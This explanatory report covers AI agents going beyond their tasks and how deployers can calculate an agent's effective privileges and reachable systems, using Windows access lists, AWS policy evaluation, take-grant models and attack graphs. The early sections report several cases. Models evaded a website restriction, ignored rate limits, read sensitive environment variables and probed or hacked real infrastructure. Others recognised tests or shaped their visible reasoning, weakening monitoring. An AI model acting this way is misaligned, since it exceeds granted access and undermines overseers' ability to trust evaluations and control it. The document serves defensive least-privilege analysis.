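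Large searches don't give a useful incident rate either, because they can include many transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to cause an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, but most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

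The wider search still makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked many serious incidents of this kind. It wasn't designed to count smaller oversteps, such as reading a file the task didn't require, so it offers less reassurance about those.

Developers also test models in simulated situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had other models conduct about 2,600 test sessions based on some 1,300 scenarios. One measure was reckless tool use, meaning consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and may be hard to reverse. Anthropic concluded that reckless and destructive actions had fallen significantly from the two previous Opus models, though milder cases still appeared in Anthropic's own use of the model.

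But models can often recognise such tests. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to judge how likely sessions were to be tests, it easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones. It had more trouble with sessions that began with real work and continued on a sandboxed computer. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the simulated results will understate the problem.

This may matter more for the newest models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Three days later, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema highlighted a figure from its system card. In 43% of the simulated sessions, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the essay, cheema objects that Anthropic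 gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

### Why agents go beyond the task

In GrantBox, the cause of the agent's behavior is known because the researchers planted the instructions. When there is no attacker, the cause has to be inferred from the circumstances and from what the model wrote while working.

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 used workarounds to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Opus 4.8's written reasoning is consistent with this. When the website restriction blocked it, the model sometimes considered whether the restriction was meant to do so. In one case it wrote that "this is getting into evasion territory", then continued because it considered the task legitimate and thought the restriction might be a mistake. In other sessions it violated its instructions by continuing to repeat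 requests after a service had told it to slow down, reasoning that giving up would waste good results.

Of the three ordinary causes of unintended use, overeager pursuit of the task best fits these examples. In each one, the model had noticed the restriction or instruction, so clearer wording might not have helped. The coding assistant that read the PC's environment variables may also have been overeager, or it may not have recognised that they contained anything sensitive.

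A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of its motives, but it can mislead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's reasoning accurately reflected what it did next, but that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. The coding assistant's "confession" is weaker evidence, because a model can give a convincing but false explanation afterwards.

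A model's tendency to explore may also change during training. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that probing of the surrounding infrastructure rose during part of one training run.

Mistaken beliefs may explain some of the hacking incidents. In the four that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An agent that believes this may treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise, including one that belongs to a real company. This explanation is less obvious for the AISI test because the internet connection was intentional. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

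## Effective privileges on one host or in one cloud account

What an agent can do depends first on its account's effective privileges, which are the permissions the account has after the platform combines all its policies, group memberships and inherited rights. A deployer can work these out before the agent starts, whichever model it runs, whereas monitoring shows what the agent has already done with its access.

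The deployer collects the account's groups, the policies that apply to it, and the rights and denials it inherits, then combines them according to the platform's rules. On Windows, a grant can override a denial, while in Amazon's cloud an explicit denial always takes precedence.

### How Windows decides on a request

When the developer signs in to her laptop, Windows creates an access token that identifies her account and every group it belongs to. Programs she starts, including the coding agent, inherit the token. Each file normally has an access list (DACL) whose entries (ACEs) allow or deny particular rights to a user or group.

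According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, Windows reads the entries in order and considers only those that match the token. If one of these entries denies any requested right, Windows refuses the request. Once the entries it has read allow every requested right, it grants the request without reading further. If it reaches the end of the list before every right is allowed, it refuses.

The order of the entries can therefore change whether Windows allows access. Microsoft's preferred order, described in *Order of ACEs in a DACL*, puts entries set directly on a file before those it inherits from its folder. Suppose a folder of customer records denies access to the Engineering group, and somebody later adds an entry to one file that lets the Testers group read it. If the developer belongs to both groups, Windows reaches the Testers entry first, so her agent can read the file. A reviewer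 who checked only the folder would expect Windows to deny access.

### A study of installed software on Windows XP

Checking an account's rights to one file is simple, but a computer has many thousands of files and settings, and the right to change one of them can lead to control of another account. Govindavajhala and Appel (2006), in *Windows Access Control Demystified*, automated the calculation of effective privileges on a single Windows XP computer. Windows then had up to 30 rights over about 15 kinds of object, compared with three rights over a few kinds in Unix.

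The tool had two parts. A scanner took about five minutes to collect access lists from the computer's files, services and registry (the database where Windows and other programs keep their settings). A logical model then took less than a second to apply Windows' rules to this data and list the ways one account could gain another's rights. The scanner needed almost no privileges, so an administrator could run it without trusting it with control of the machine.

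The model also covered cases in which the access list does not determine access. *Automatic Configuration Vulnerability Analysis* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2007) explains that a file with no access list is open to everyone. A file's owner can always change its list, and so can obtain any access to it. Some account-wide privileges, such as the privilege to take ownership of any file, lead to control of the whole computer.

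The 2006 study examined standard installations of software from Adobe, AOL, Macromedia and Microsoft on a professionally managed network. Ordinary users there could gain administrator rights by several routes because the vendors had set permissions too broadly. None of these routes required a bug in a program's code.

Some of these routes went through services, which are programs that run in the background, typically under an account with full control of the machine. Anyone with the right to configure a service can choose which program it runs and under which account, and can therefore take over the computer. By default, Windows XP gave every signed-in user this right over two networking services. Microsoft corrected the settings in August 2004, but the network in the study still lacked the update in September 2005.

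Microsoft's documentation warned that only administrators should have the right to configure a service, but it didn't make clear that this right includes choosing the account the service runs under. Govindavajhala and Appel suggest that some developers wanted to let users start and stop a service, and did so by granting them every right over it.

Their 2007 paper found similar problems in products from IBM, Cisco, Symantec and Trend Micro. Any user could alter 354 program files in IBM's Lotus Notes and 103 in Trend Micro's antivirus software. Installing the antivirus software had made one computer less secure.

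These findings show why a deployer needs to examine installed software as well as the agent's account. An agent running as an ordinary user on one of those computers could have gained administrator rights, even though its list of groups would not have shown this. The findings are old and don't show how current products are configured.

The model's results included some routes that would not work in practice, such as one that depended on guessing a difficult file name. The model could also miss routes, because it covered only files, services and the registry, and because Windows works out some of a user's rights at sign-in by rules that Microsoft had not fully documented. Miller's larger set TA, by contrast, is certain to contain everything an account can cause.

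Other researchers extended this kind of analysis beyond Windows. *NETRA* (Naldurg, Schwoon and colleagues, 2006) used one method to analyse both Windows XP and SELinux, a stricter form of access control for Linux, and found weaknesses in the default configurations of both. Android allows an operation only if several access policies all permit it. *PolyScope* (2023) works out which potentially harmful operations the combined policies permit, so that testers know where to look for vulnerabilities.

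### How AWS combines policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also has several kinds of policy. Suppose one of the company's CI jobs takes on a deployment role in its AWS account. Any of these could affect what the role can do:

| Policy | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | A user, group or role | Grants rights |
| Resource-based | One resource, such as a storage bucket | Grants rights over that resource |
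| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Limits the rights that other policies grant |
| Organisation policy | Whole accounts | Limits what the account's users and roles can do, or what anyone can do to its resources |
| Session policy | One temporary sign-in | Limits that sign-in |

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the main rules for combining them. For a resource that has no policy of its own, and leaving session policies aside, the effective permissions are

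E = (I ∩ B ∩ O) ∖ D,

where I is what the identity-based policies allow, B is what the boundary allows, O is what the organisation's policies allow, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. Suppose the role's own policies let it read, write and delete stored files, its boundary allows only reading and writing, and the organisation's policies allow all three but deny writing to backups. The role can then read any file and write to any file except a backup, but it can't delete anything.

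If a resource has its own policy, a grant in either that policy or an identity-based one is usually enough within a single account. According to AWS (2025), when the resource's policy grants an action to a specific session of a role, a boundary that merely omits the action doesn't block it. A bucket's policy could therefore let a session of the deployment role delete files despite the boundary, unless the company writes an explicit denial.

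### Testing every possible request

A company can test an AWS access policy by trying individual requests, but there are far too many possible requests to try them all. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that analyzes all possible requests at once.

Zelkova first translates the policy into a logical formula with variables for who is asking (p), the action (a) and the resource (r), plus any conditions such as the network address. If the policy has allowing statements A₁, A₂ and so on, and denying statements D₁, D₂ and so on, the formula is

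P(p, a, r) = (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …).

Zelkova translates a company's access policy into a logical formula, P, that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The company writes a second policy, U, describing the most it is willing to permit, such as everything except deleting backups. Zelkova then checks whether P implies U, meaning that U allows every request P allows. It uses SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a formula or prove that none exist, to look for a request that P allows and U doesn't. If they prove there is none, the company's policy can't allow any user to delete a backup, under any file name or from any address.

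Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second lets everyone read all the course files, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova shows that the second policy allows everything the first does. The first doesn't allow everything the second does, because the second also lets any member of the public read the class roster, which its author probably didn't intend.

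Simpler tools search policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that stands for every user, but they can miss the effect of conditions. In another example from the paper, two policies for a message queue both appear to accept messages only from one named source. However, one checks the source only if the request states one, so anyone can send a message by leaving it out. Zelkova distinguishes the two. It returns "unknown" if it can't handle part of a policy or runs out of time, and a deployer shouldn't treat that as a pass.

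The original Zelkova analysed one policy at a time, which isn't always enough. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace that tries to read a bucket of photos in a different AWS account. AWS refuses if the bucket's policy trusts Ace's account but nobody in that account has given Ace permission. It also refuses if Ace has permission from its own account but the bucket has no policy. If both grants exist, AWS allows the request, even though the bucket's policy never names Ace. A tool that required each policy to allow the request separately would wrongly conclude that AWS refuses it, because the bucket's policy alone doesn't appear to admit Ace.

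Barnett and colleagues at AWS modeled how the policies interact and compared the model with the software that makes the real decisions. The two agreed in all of the roughly 1,500 test cases, which covered the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes. The tests also revealed two unusual situations that AWS's public documentation had not described correctly, and AWS has since changed it. A deployer who followed the original documentation could have worked out the wrong privileges in those cases.

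### What customers can check

AWS customers can use this kind of reasoning through Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the service checks whether a policy grants access from outside the customer's account or organisation. In the rare cases where it can't tell, it reports that the policy does, because AWS prefers a false alarm to a missed grant.

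A separate analysis covers the company's own users and roles. The company selects the resources to monitor, and the service lists who can access each one and their total effective permissions on it. If the company selects its customer database, for example, it can see whether an agent's role is on the list. The analysis doesn't cover resources that nobody selected, so it isn't a complete inventory of what the agent can reach.

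The company can also check a policy before using it. One check tests whether a new version allows anything the old one didn't. Another, described in AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* (2025), tests whether a policy allows particular actions or access to particular resources. The company could run either check automatically whenever somebody proposes a change to an agent's role.

Even a correct proof covers only the policies included in the analysis. If the deployment role can start a maintenance job that runs under a second role, AWS may correctly find that the deployment role can't delete backups, even though the job can. In Miller's terms, the proof covers the role's permissions but not its full authority. The same problem arises between platforms, for example when a file on the laptop contains a cloud key.

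### Permissions granted and permissions used

Comparing an account's permissions with the ones it has used can also reveal excess access. If the deployment role has 40 permissions and used 6 in the last 90 days, then the other 34, or 85%, went unused.

IAM Access Analyzer reports roles, passwords, access keys and permissions that have gone unused for a period the customer chooses, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. An unused access key still works, so it is often a good first thing to check.

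The role may still need some of the 34 permissions behind the 85% figure, for example to restore a backup or undo a failed release, which might not happen in a given 90 days. Removing those permissions could hinder recovery in an emergency. Past use is also a less reliable guide to the permissions needed by an agent than to those needed by a program that repeats the same steps, because the agent's next task may be quite different.

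The figure can also be incomplete. AWS tracks whether a role has used each service, but tracks individual actions only for some services. It counts only permissions from the identity-based policies attached to the role, so the total leaves out rights granted by a resource's own policy.

The figure also doesn't show that the 6 used permissions are safe. It counts permission to delete a database the same as permission to list its name, and permission for one bucket the same as permission for every bucket. An agent may use a permission without needing it. If an overeager agent read a password it didn't need, the permission to read passwords would count as used.

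The comparison is most useful as a list of permissions to review with the role's owner, who can remove those that nobody can justify and move rarely needed ones to a separate emergency role.

### Default permissions in Amazon's AgentCore toolkit

A new agent has no record of use, so its default permissions matter more. The starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents, can automatically create the role an agent runs under. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that this role's permissions applied across the whole AWS account rather than only to the new agent's own resources. An agent with the role could read every other agent's stored memory, start any other agent, run code in any of the account's AgentCore code interpreters and download any software image from the account's registry.

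Unit 42 reported this to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS now warns in its documentation that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes" and doesn't recommend them for production. AWS also told Unit 42 that the roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It advises customers to create a custom role for each production agent. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells tools for finding excess permissions, but AWS's statement supports Unit 42's description of the defaults.

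The warning doesn't narrow roles that a company has already created, so a test agent that later goes into production could keep its original access. A report on permissions unused for 90 days couldn't show the excess permissions until the agent had existed that long, but checking the role's policy could reveal them before the agent first ran.

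## Calculating what can be reached from a starting account

An account's effective privileges cover only what that account may do directly. To find everything the account can bring about, a deployer has to follow each permission to the account or system it opens, then follow the permissions available there, and so on. Computer scientists have studied this calculation since the 1970s. No method works for every system, but fast methods exist for systems with certain restrictions.

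### The access matrix and the safety question

An access matrix is a table with a row for each account or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists the rights that the one has over the other. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe two programs called Sam and Joe. Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

| | Code | Data |
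|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A command changes the matrix by adding or removing rights, programs or files, but only if certain rights are already present. For example, one command lets a program that owns a file give any other program the right to read it.

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could ever give a particular account a particular right. The current matrix alone isn't enough to answer it. For example, Joe has no right to write to Data now, but Sam could give him one at any time.

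Owners can usually give their rights away, so it is often trivially true that a right can spread to others. Harrison and colleagues suggest first removing from the access matrix anyone trusted not to pass the right on, then asking what the others could do. A deployer who follows this advice has to decide which people and programs to trust. An agent that reads text from strangers is a poor candidate for that trust, because prompt injection could lead it to pass on a right its owner would have kept.

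Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. They showed that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of programs, each owning the next, stands for the tape. Rights stand for the symbols and the machine's current state, and each command carries out one step of the computation. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another program. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach that state, so none can determine whether the right will ever appear.

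This result rules out a universal method, but somebody may still be able to prove that one company's arrangement is safe, or find an algorithm for a whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do that for every grammar, but most languages have grammars that pass a simpler test that proves they are unambiguous.

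The 1976 proof concerned whether a right could appear anywhere new in the matrix. A deployer usually has a narrower question, such as whether the agent's account could ever read the customer database. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that this narrower question is also undecidable, which other researchers had asserted, apparently without a proof. They also found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had repeated, but neither undermines the main theorem.

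A search can still prove that an account can obtain a right, by finding a sequence of commands that leads to it. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes programs that look for such a sequence. If a program is still searching after a week, nobody knows whether a longer search would succeed.

### What restrictions make possible

Researchers then looked for restrictions that would make the question answerable. Harrison and colleagues had found two, and Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, summarises later results:

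| What the commands may do | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| Anything the 1976 model allows | No |
| Add things but never remove them, with two tests per command | No |
| Add things but never remove them, with one test per command | Yes |
| Make only one change each | Yes, but probably slowly if the method must handle any set of such commands |
| Anything except create programs or files | Yes, but probably slowly |
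| Follow the four take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

In the second row, the matrix can grow forever even if nobody ever loses a right, because the commands can keep creating new programs. Without creation, the number of possible matrices is finite, so a computer could in principle try them all, but there may be too many to try in practice.

The take-grant model draws the system as a graph. Its points are subjects, such as users and running programs, or objects, such as files. An arrow from one point to another lists the rights that the first has over the second. Rights can change in four ways:

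- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds.

Suppose an agent has the take right over a service account, and the service account can read a customer database. The agent can then take the right to read the database. If both cooperate, the service account can also get rights from the agent. The service account creates a new object, with take and grant rights over it. The agent takes the grant right over the object from the service account and uses it to give the object one of the agent's own rights. The service account then takes that right from the object.

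Rights can therefore pass in either direction between two cooperating subjects joined by a "take" or "grant" arrow, whichever way the arrow points. A group of subjects linked by such arrows, which Bishop calls an island, can share every right that any one of them holds. To find out whether a right can travel further, a program looks for certain kinds of path between islands and at either end of the route. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph. Lipton and Snyder (1977) published a method of this kind in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, a year after the undecidability proof.

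The difference comes from fixing the rules in advance. In the 1976 model, each system has its own commands, and a designer can choose commands that carry out any computation. In the take-grant model, every system has the same four rules, so researchers could work out once which patterns of arrows let a right pass. The question can therefore be answered even though new programs and files can still appear without limit.

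The basic question assumes that everyone cooperates. Bishop also describes a stricter one, which is whether an account could gain a right if nobody who held it at the start granted it to anyone else. A program can answer that in linear time too. The basic question is appropriate for a company whose agents might follow planted instructions, and the stricter one for a company that can rely on the original holders to refuse to grant the right.

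The model's simplicity also limits what it can describe. Its rules pass rights along chains, so they cannot directly express that a database requires both a network connection and a password obtained elsewhere. According to *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022), early criticism that the model represented real systems poorly led researchers to develop other kinds of graphs.

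### Attack graphs and model checking

An attack graph shows how access to one account or system can lead to others. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines it more narrowly as a compact representation of every path that ends with an intruder achieving a goal. The same graph can describe an agent that makes a mistake or goes too far in pursuing its task, because the routes depend on the access available, not on motive.

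Security teams originally drew these graphs by hand. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work with model checking in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). A model checker explores the states a system can enter and reports whether any of them breaks a given rule, such as "an intruder never gains administrator rights on the database server". An ordinary model checker gives only one example of a violation, but Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to produce all of them.

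They define an attack graph as

G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ),

where S is a set of states, τ contains the possible steps from one state to another, S₀ contains the starting states, and Sₛ contains the states in which the intruder has succeeded. Each state describes the whole network, including its connections and all the access the intruder has gained so far.

The first example had two target machines behind a firewall, and the tool analysed it in about five seconds. An expanded version added two machines, four kinds of attack and some further details. Its graph had 5,948 states and 68,364 steps, and took two hours to produce. Model checking took five minutes of that time, and building the graph took the rest.

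The number of states grows quickly because each new piece of access can combine with all the others. If an intruder could gain 20 pieces of access independently, there would be 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. Many paths through the graph would differ only in the order of the same steps. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that no existing system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines.

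### Logic rules and access that is never lost

Later that year, *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presented a much faster approach. Like the Windows XP study, which Govindavajhala and Appel also carried out, MulVAL applies logical rules to configuration data, but it does so across a whole network.

MulVAL starts with facts, such as which programs run on a machine and which machines can connect to each other. It then applies 24 general rules to derive new facts. Under one rule, somebody who controls a machine can connect to any other machine that the network lets it connect to. Once MulVAL has derived everything it can, it compares the result with a list of the access the company wants to allow. It can also just report who can reach what.

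The main simplification is assuming that access, once gained, is never lost. The program can then keep a single growing list of facts, without tracking the order in which somebody might obtain them or recording every combination. The set of machines and accounts is fixed at the start, so the list can't grow forever as the 1976 matrix could.

In tests on simulated networks, MulVAL took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. Doubling the number of machines roughly quadrupled the time, as one would expect from a rule that considers every pair of machines.

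Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, extended MulVAL to draw the complete attack graph. Each point in the graph stands for one fact instead of the state of the whole network. Some facts have several explanations, any one of which is enough. Each explanation may have several conditions, all of which must hold. The number of points and arrows grows at most with the square of the number of machines.

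They generated graphs for networks of up to 1,000 machines, even with every machine connected to every other, though the largest almost filled the test computer's memory. They found that Sheyner's tool took about 15 minutes on a network of 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each, and produced a graph with 10 million arrows. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) describes another design, which scales almost in proportion to the size of a typical network.

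Listing every route is still impractical, because the number of routes can grow exponentially even when the graph is small. An earlier version of MulVAL that listed every route ran into this problem on a real network of only 20 machines. A deployer who wants to know what an agent can reach doesn't need such a list.

MulVAL also helped administrators decide which software flaws to fix. The Princeton team ran it on three groups of machines in a network with 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one would have let an outsider reach users' files, and the administrators fixed it. The other three required an account on the workstation. The administrators trusted everyone who had one, so they could leave those flaws unfixed and avoid restarting the machines. If they had then given an account to an agent that might follow a stranger's instructions, they would have had to run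 the analysis again without assuming that every account holder could be trusted.

### The procedure and a worked example

The calculation needs a list of items, which may be accounts, tools, credentials, network positions or data, and the conditions for reaching each one. It starts with a set R₀ that contains only the agent's account, A. In each round, it adds every item whose conditions are all in the set already:

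Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {x : all the conditions for x are in Rₙ}.

If there are several ways to reach an item, each way has its own list of conditions, and the procedure adds the item to the set once all the conditions on any one list are met. The procedure stops when a round adds nothing. This must happen eventually, because every earlier round adds at least one item and the number of items is finite.

In an invented example, an agent's account A is allowed to use a workflow tool W and a CI runner R. Here R without a number is the runner, while R₀, R₁ and so on are the sets. W gives access to customer records H and a database password S. R gives access to a deployment key K and a position T on the company's internal network. K gives access to the production system P. Reaching the database D requires both T and S.

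- **Start:** the set contains only A.
- **Round 1** adds W and R, which A may use directly.
- **Round 2** adds H and S through W, and K and T through R.
- **Round 3** adds P, because K is in the set, and D, because T and S both are.
- **Round 4** adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

The account has two direct permissions but can reach eight items. Even for this small example, a model checker that recorded every combination of access would have to check 41 states.

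The deployer has to work out effective privileges first. For example, if a policy denies the runner access to K, the deployer should leave "R gives K" off the list. The procedure only adds items, so it can't handle a denial that takes effect halfway through.

The calculation also needs a fixed list of accounts and machines, but some tools let an agent create new ones. The deployer can often use one item to represent all the machines an agent could create in the same way. In the Hugging Face incident, a single item for "a machine with the CI tag" would have covered all 181 nodes.

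### The effect of removing one permission

To test a proposed change, the deployer removes one link and repeats the calculation:

| Access removed | Items still reachable | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | W, R, H, S, K, T, P, D | 8 |
| A's use of W | R, K, T, P | 4 |
| A's use of R | W, H, S | 3 |
| R's access to K | W, R, H, S, T, D | 6 |
| W's access to S | W, R, H, K, T, P | 6 |

Removing A's use of the workflow tool also puts the database out of reach, although the agent can still reach the network position it would need. Removing A's use of the runner has the largest effect, but the agent may need the runner to test its code. Removing the runner's access to K keeps the agent out of production and still lets it run tests.

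The number of items doesn't measure how much a change matters. The last two rows both leave six items, but in one the agent can reach the database and in the other it can reach production. To protect the database and production while keeping both tools, the company could remove the runner's access to K and the workflow tool's access to S.

In this example it is easy to find the fewest changes that protect a given item. Sheyner and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for attack graphs in general, so no known method is always fast. But it is quick to check whether a proposed set of changes works. The deployer can start with a set that works, then restore each removed permission in turn and leave it in place if the protected items stay out of reach. Undoing any of the remaining changes would then put a protected item within reach, although a different, smaller set might also have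 worked.

A deployer can also add access to the calculation to see what could be reached if a tool had an undiscovered flaw or a colleague gave the runner another key. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel tested hypothetical flaws on a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software. MulVAL took 12 seconds to calculate the effects of a flaw in each kind separately and 273 seconds to do so for every pair.

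### How separate reviews could miss the database

Suppose the company's network team reviews the runner and a different team reviews the workflow tool. The network team finds that jobs on the runner can connect to D, but D requires a password the runner doesn't have. The team reasonably concludes that the runner can't read D.

The workflow team finds the password S in its tool but knows that D accepts connections only from the internal network, which the tool can't reach. The team concludes, also reasonably, that nobody can use the password from the tool.

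Each team's conclusion is correct for the system it reviewed. But A can use both systems, and neither team had a reason to look for an account that can. A combined list shows the problem in the third round. To combine their lists, the teams would need to use the same names for the password, the database and the agent's account, but they would not need to understand each other's systems in detail.

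### False routes

The calculation may include a route that wouldn't work in practice. In the example, "W gives S" could mean that the agent can read the password, or only that it can run workflows that use it. If the workflow tool hides the password, as n8n does, the agent can't use it from the runner. D should then be on the list only if the workflow tool can itself connect to the database. More precise entries, such as "can read S" and "can run a workflow that uses S", would remove the false route.

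The assumption that access is never lost can also create false routes. The agent may hold the network position T only while a job is running. If it can get the password only after the job finishes, it never has both at once, but the procedure still adds D. Often the agent can start another job, so the assumption does no harm. It matters more for access that somebody grants once and then withdraws.

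A person may also block a route listed as open, for example by refusing to approve a deployment. The deployer can add that approval as a condition for reaching P, unless the agent works under an approver's account.

Drawings of the graph can also contain misleading arrows. Control of a machine may let somebody change its files, and changing certain files may give control of the machine. The rounds handle this correctly, because neither item joins the set until something else leads to one of them. But when Ou, Boyer and McQueen drew the graph afterwards, some arrows formed loops that didn't show how anything could be reached. They described a way to find these arrows but left it for future work.

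False routes waste a reviewer's time and may lead a company to remove harmless access, but they don't make the result unsafe. If the list of items and conditions is complete, the result is like Miller's set TA, and the agent can't reach anything outside it.

### Missing routes

That guarantee fails if the list is incomplete. Sheyner and colleagues proved only that their graphs include every attack that someone can build from the steps in the model. If nobody records that the runner holds K, the procedure won't find P.

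Collecting the data can be harder than analyzing it. MulVAL's scanner took about four minutes on one machine, while the analysis of 2,000 machines took 16 seconds. Administrators of a network that size would also have had to supply about 3,000 lines stating where the company kept its data.

MulVAL's rules were incomplete as well. They covered 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the database it used, and left out those that only exposed or altered data. They also didn't cover *sudo*, a standard program that lets permitted users run commands as another user. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel expected to need extra rules for the normal behaviour of a few such programs. A company that runs agents may need more of these rules, because CI runners, workflow tools and remote sessions extend an agent's reach when they work normally.

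Information can also reach an account that has no right to read it. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* points out that the take-grant model shows whether a user can obtain the right to open a file, but not whether the user can get the contents another way. Bishop gives the example of somebody who is shown a document. In the worked example, another workflow might post a daily summary of the production system to a chat channel that the agent reads. Removing K would stop the agent from using P, but the agent could still read the summary.

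Bishop's paper adds four rules for finding paths along which information can pass between users without either gaining a new right. In one, a user writes to a shared file and another reads it. A deployer who is worried about leaks needs to include these paths, but one who only wants to know whether the agent can deploy code may not need to.

Finally, real software may not behave as its documentation says. Bishop calls a model "safe" if it has no route to the forbidden right, and a system "secure" only if the software also implements the model correctly. AWS's tests of its authorization rules showed that even the supplier's own description can be wrong.

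### Reachable does not mean likely

The procedure shows what an agent could reach, but not how often it would try. P and D both appear in round 3, but an agent might use the deployment key during its normal work and never look for the database password. The round number shows only how many stages of access come first, not how difficult they are, since a single stage might take one click or a week of work.

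Some researchers add probabilities to the graph. In their first example, Sheyner and colleagues assumed a chance of detection for each kind of attack and calculated that an intruder who chose the best route would succeed unnoticed 20% of the time. Monitoring the connection between the two target machines reduced this to 2.5%, while monitoring the database server reduced it only to 16%. They chose the detection rates arbitrarily, so the comparison illustrates the method but isn't evidence about real networks.

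Good estimates for agents would be harder to obtain, because an agent's behaviour varies with the model, the task and the text it reads. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If an agent looked for a missing password in 1% of tasks and for a way onto the internal network in 1%, multiplying the two rates would give one task in 10,000 in which it did both. But an overeager agent that has already looked for one is probably much more likely to look for the other.

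## Attack-path maps of working organisations

No large organisation has a ready list of the accounts, credentials and connections needed to calculate reachability, so someone has to collect this data from its systems. In 2007, Microsoft researchers analysed such data for nearly 200,000 machines. Security teams now use a program called BloodHound to map access across directories, code repositories and cloud accounts.

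### Heat-ray and the 2007 data

When the developer signs in to a Windows computer on the company's network, the computer keeps a ticket that lets it act for her on other machines without asking for her password each time. Anyone with full control of that computer can use the ticket too. If she is an administrator on other machines, they can also take control of those machines, and then of the accounts of people signed in there. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) named this the identity snowball attack in *Heat-ray*.

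Their graph had points for machines, accounts and groups, and four kinds of link:

- from a machine to an account that signed in to it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine its members administer

Dunagan and colleagues studied data from one unnamed organisation, covering eight and a half days in March 2007. The data included 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, joined by about 4.5 million links. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had signed in to, and 981 of these had routes to more than 1,000 other machines.

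That figure assumes people keep signing in to the same machines. The researchers also tested the assumption most favourable to the organisation, in which every ticket disappeared right after sign-in and nobody repeated a sign-in. Even then, at least half of the 100 starting machines sampled gave access to more than 700 others within a day.

Because nobody can review 4.5 million links by hand, Heat-ray looks for a small set whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. This problem is called sparsest cut. Solving it exactly would take too long, so the program searches outward from a sample of points and counts the shortest paths that cross each link e. This count, b(e), is the benefit of removing the link. For example, if a group of 5,000 accounts has administrator rights on one shared machine, the link from the group to the machine may lie on a path from each account, so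 it scores highly.

Removing a link also has a cost, because somebody may need the access for work. Heat-ray estimates the cost as

c(e) = w · f(e) + w₀,

where f(e) is a list of 12 counts, such as how many groups and machines connect to either end of the link, and w and w₀ are weights that the program learns. If the administrator accepts a removal, the program adjusts the weights to bring c(e) below b(e). If she refuses, it adjusts them to bring c(e) above b(e). The next round of suggestions uses the new costs.

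Each round produced 900 suggestions. Over ten rounds the researchers accepted 1,745 of the 9,000, following guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators. The whole exercise took less than three hours. They compared the result with simpler rules:

| Change to the map | Starting machines, out of 1,000, with a route to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 large groups | Over 503 |
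| Let each powerful account sign in to only one machine | Over 776 |
| Both of these rules | Over 240 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
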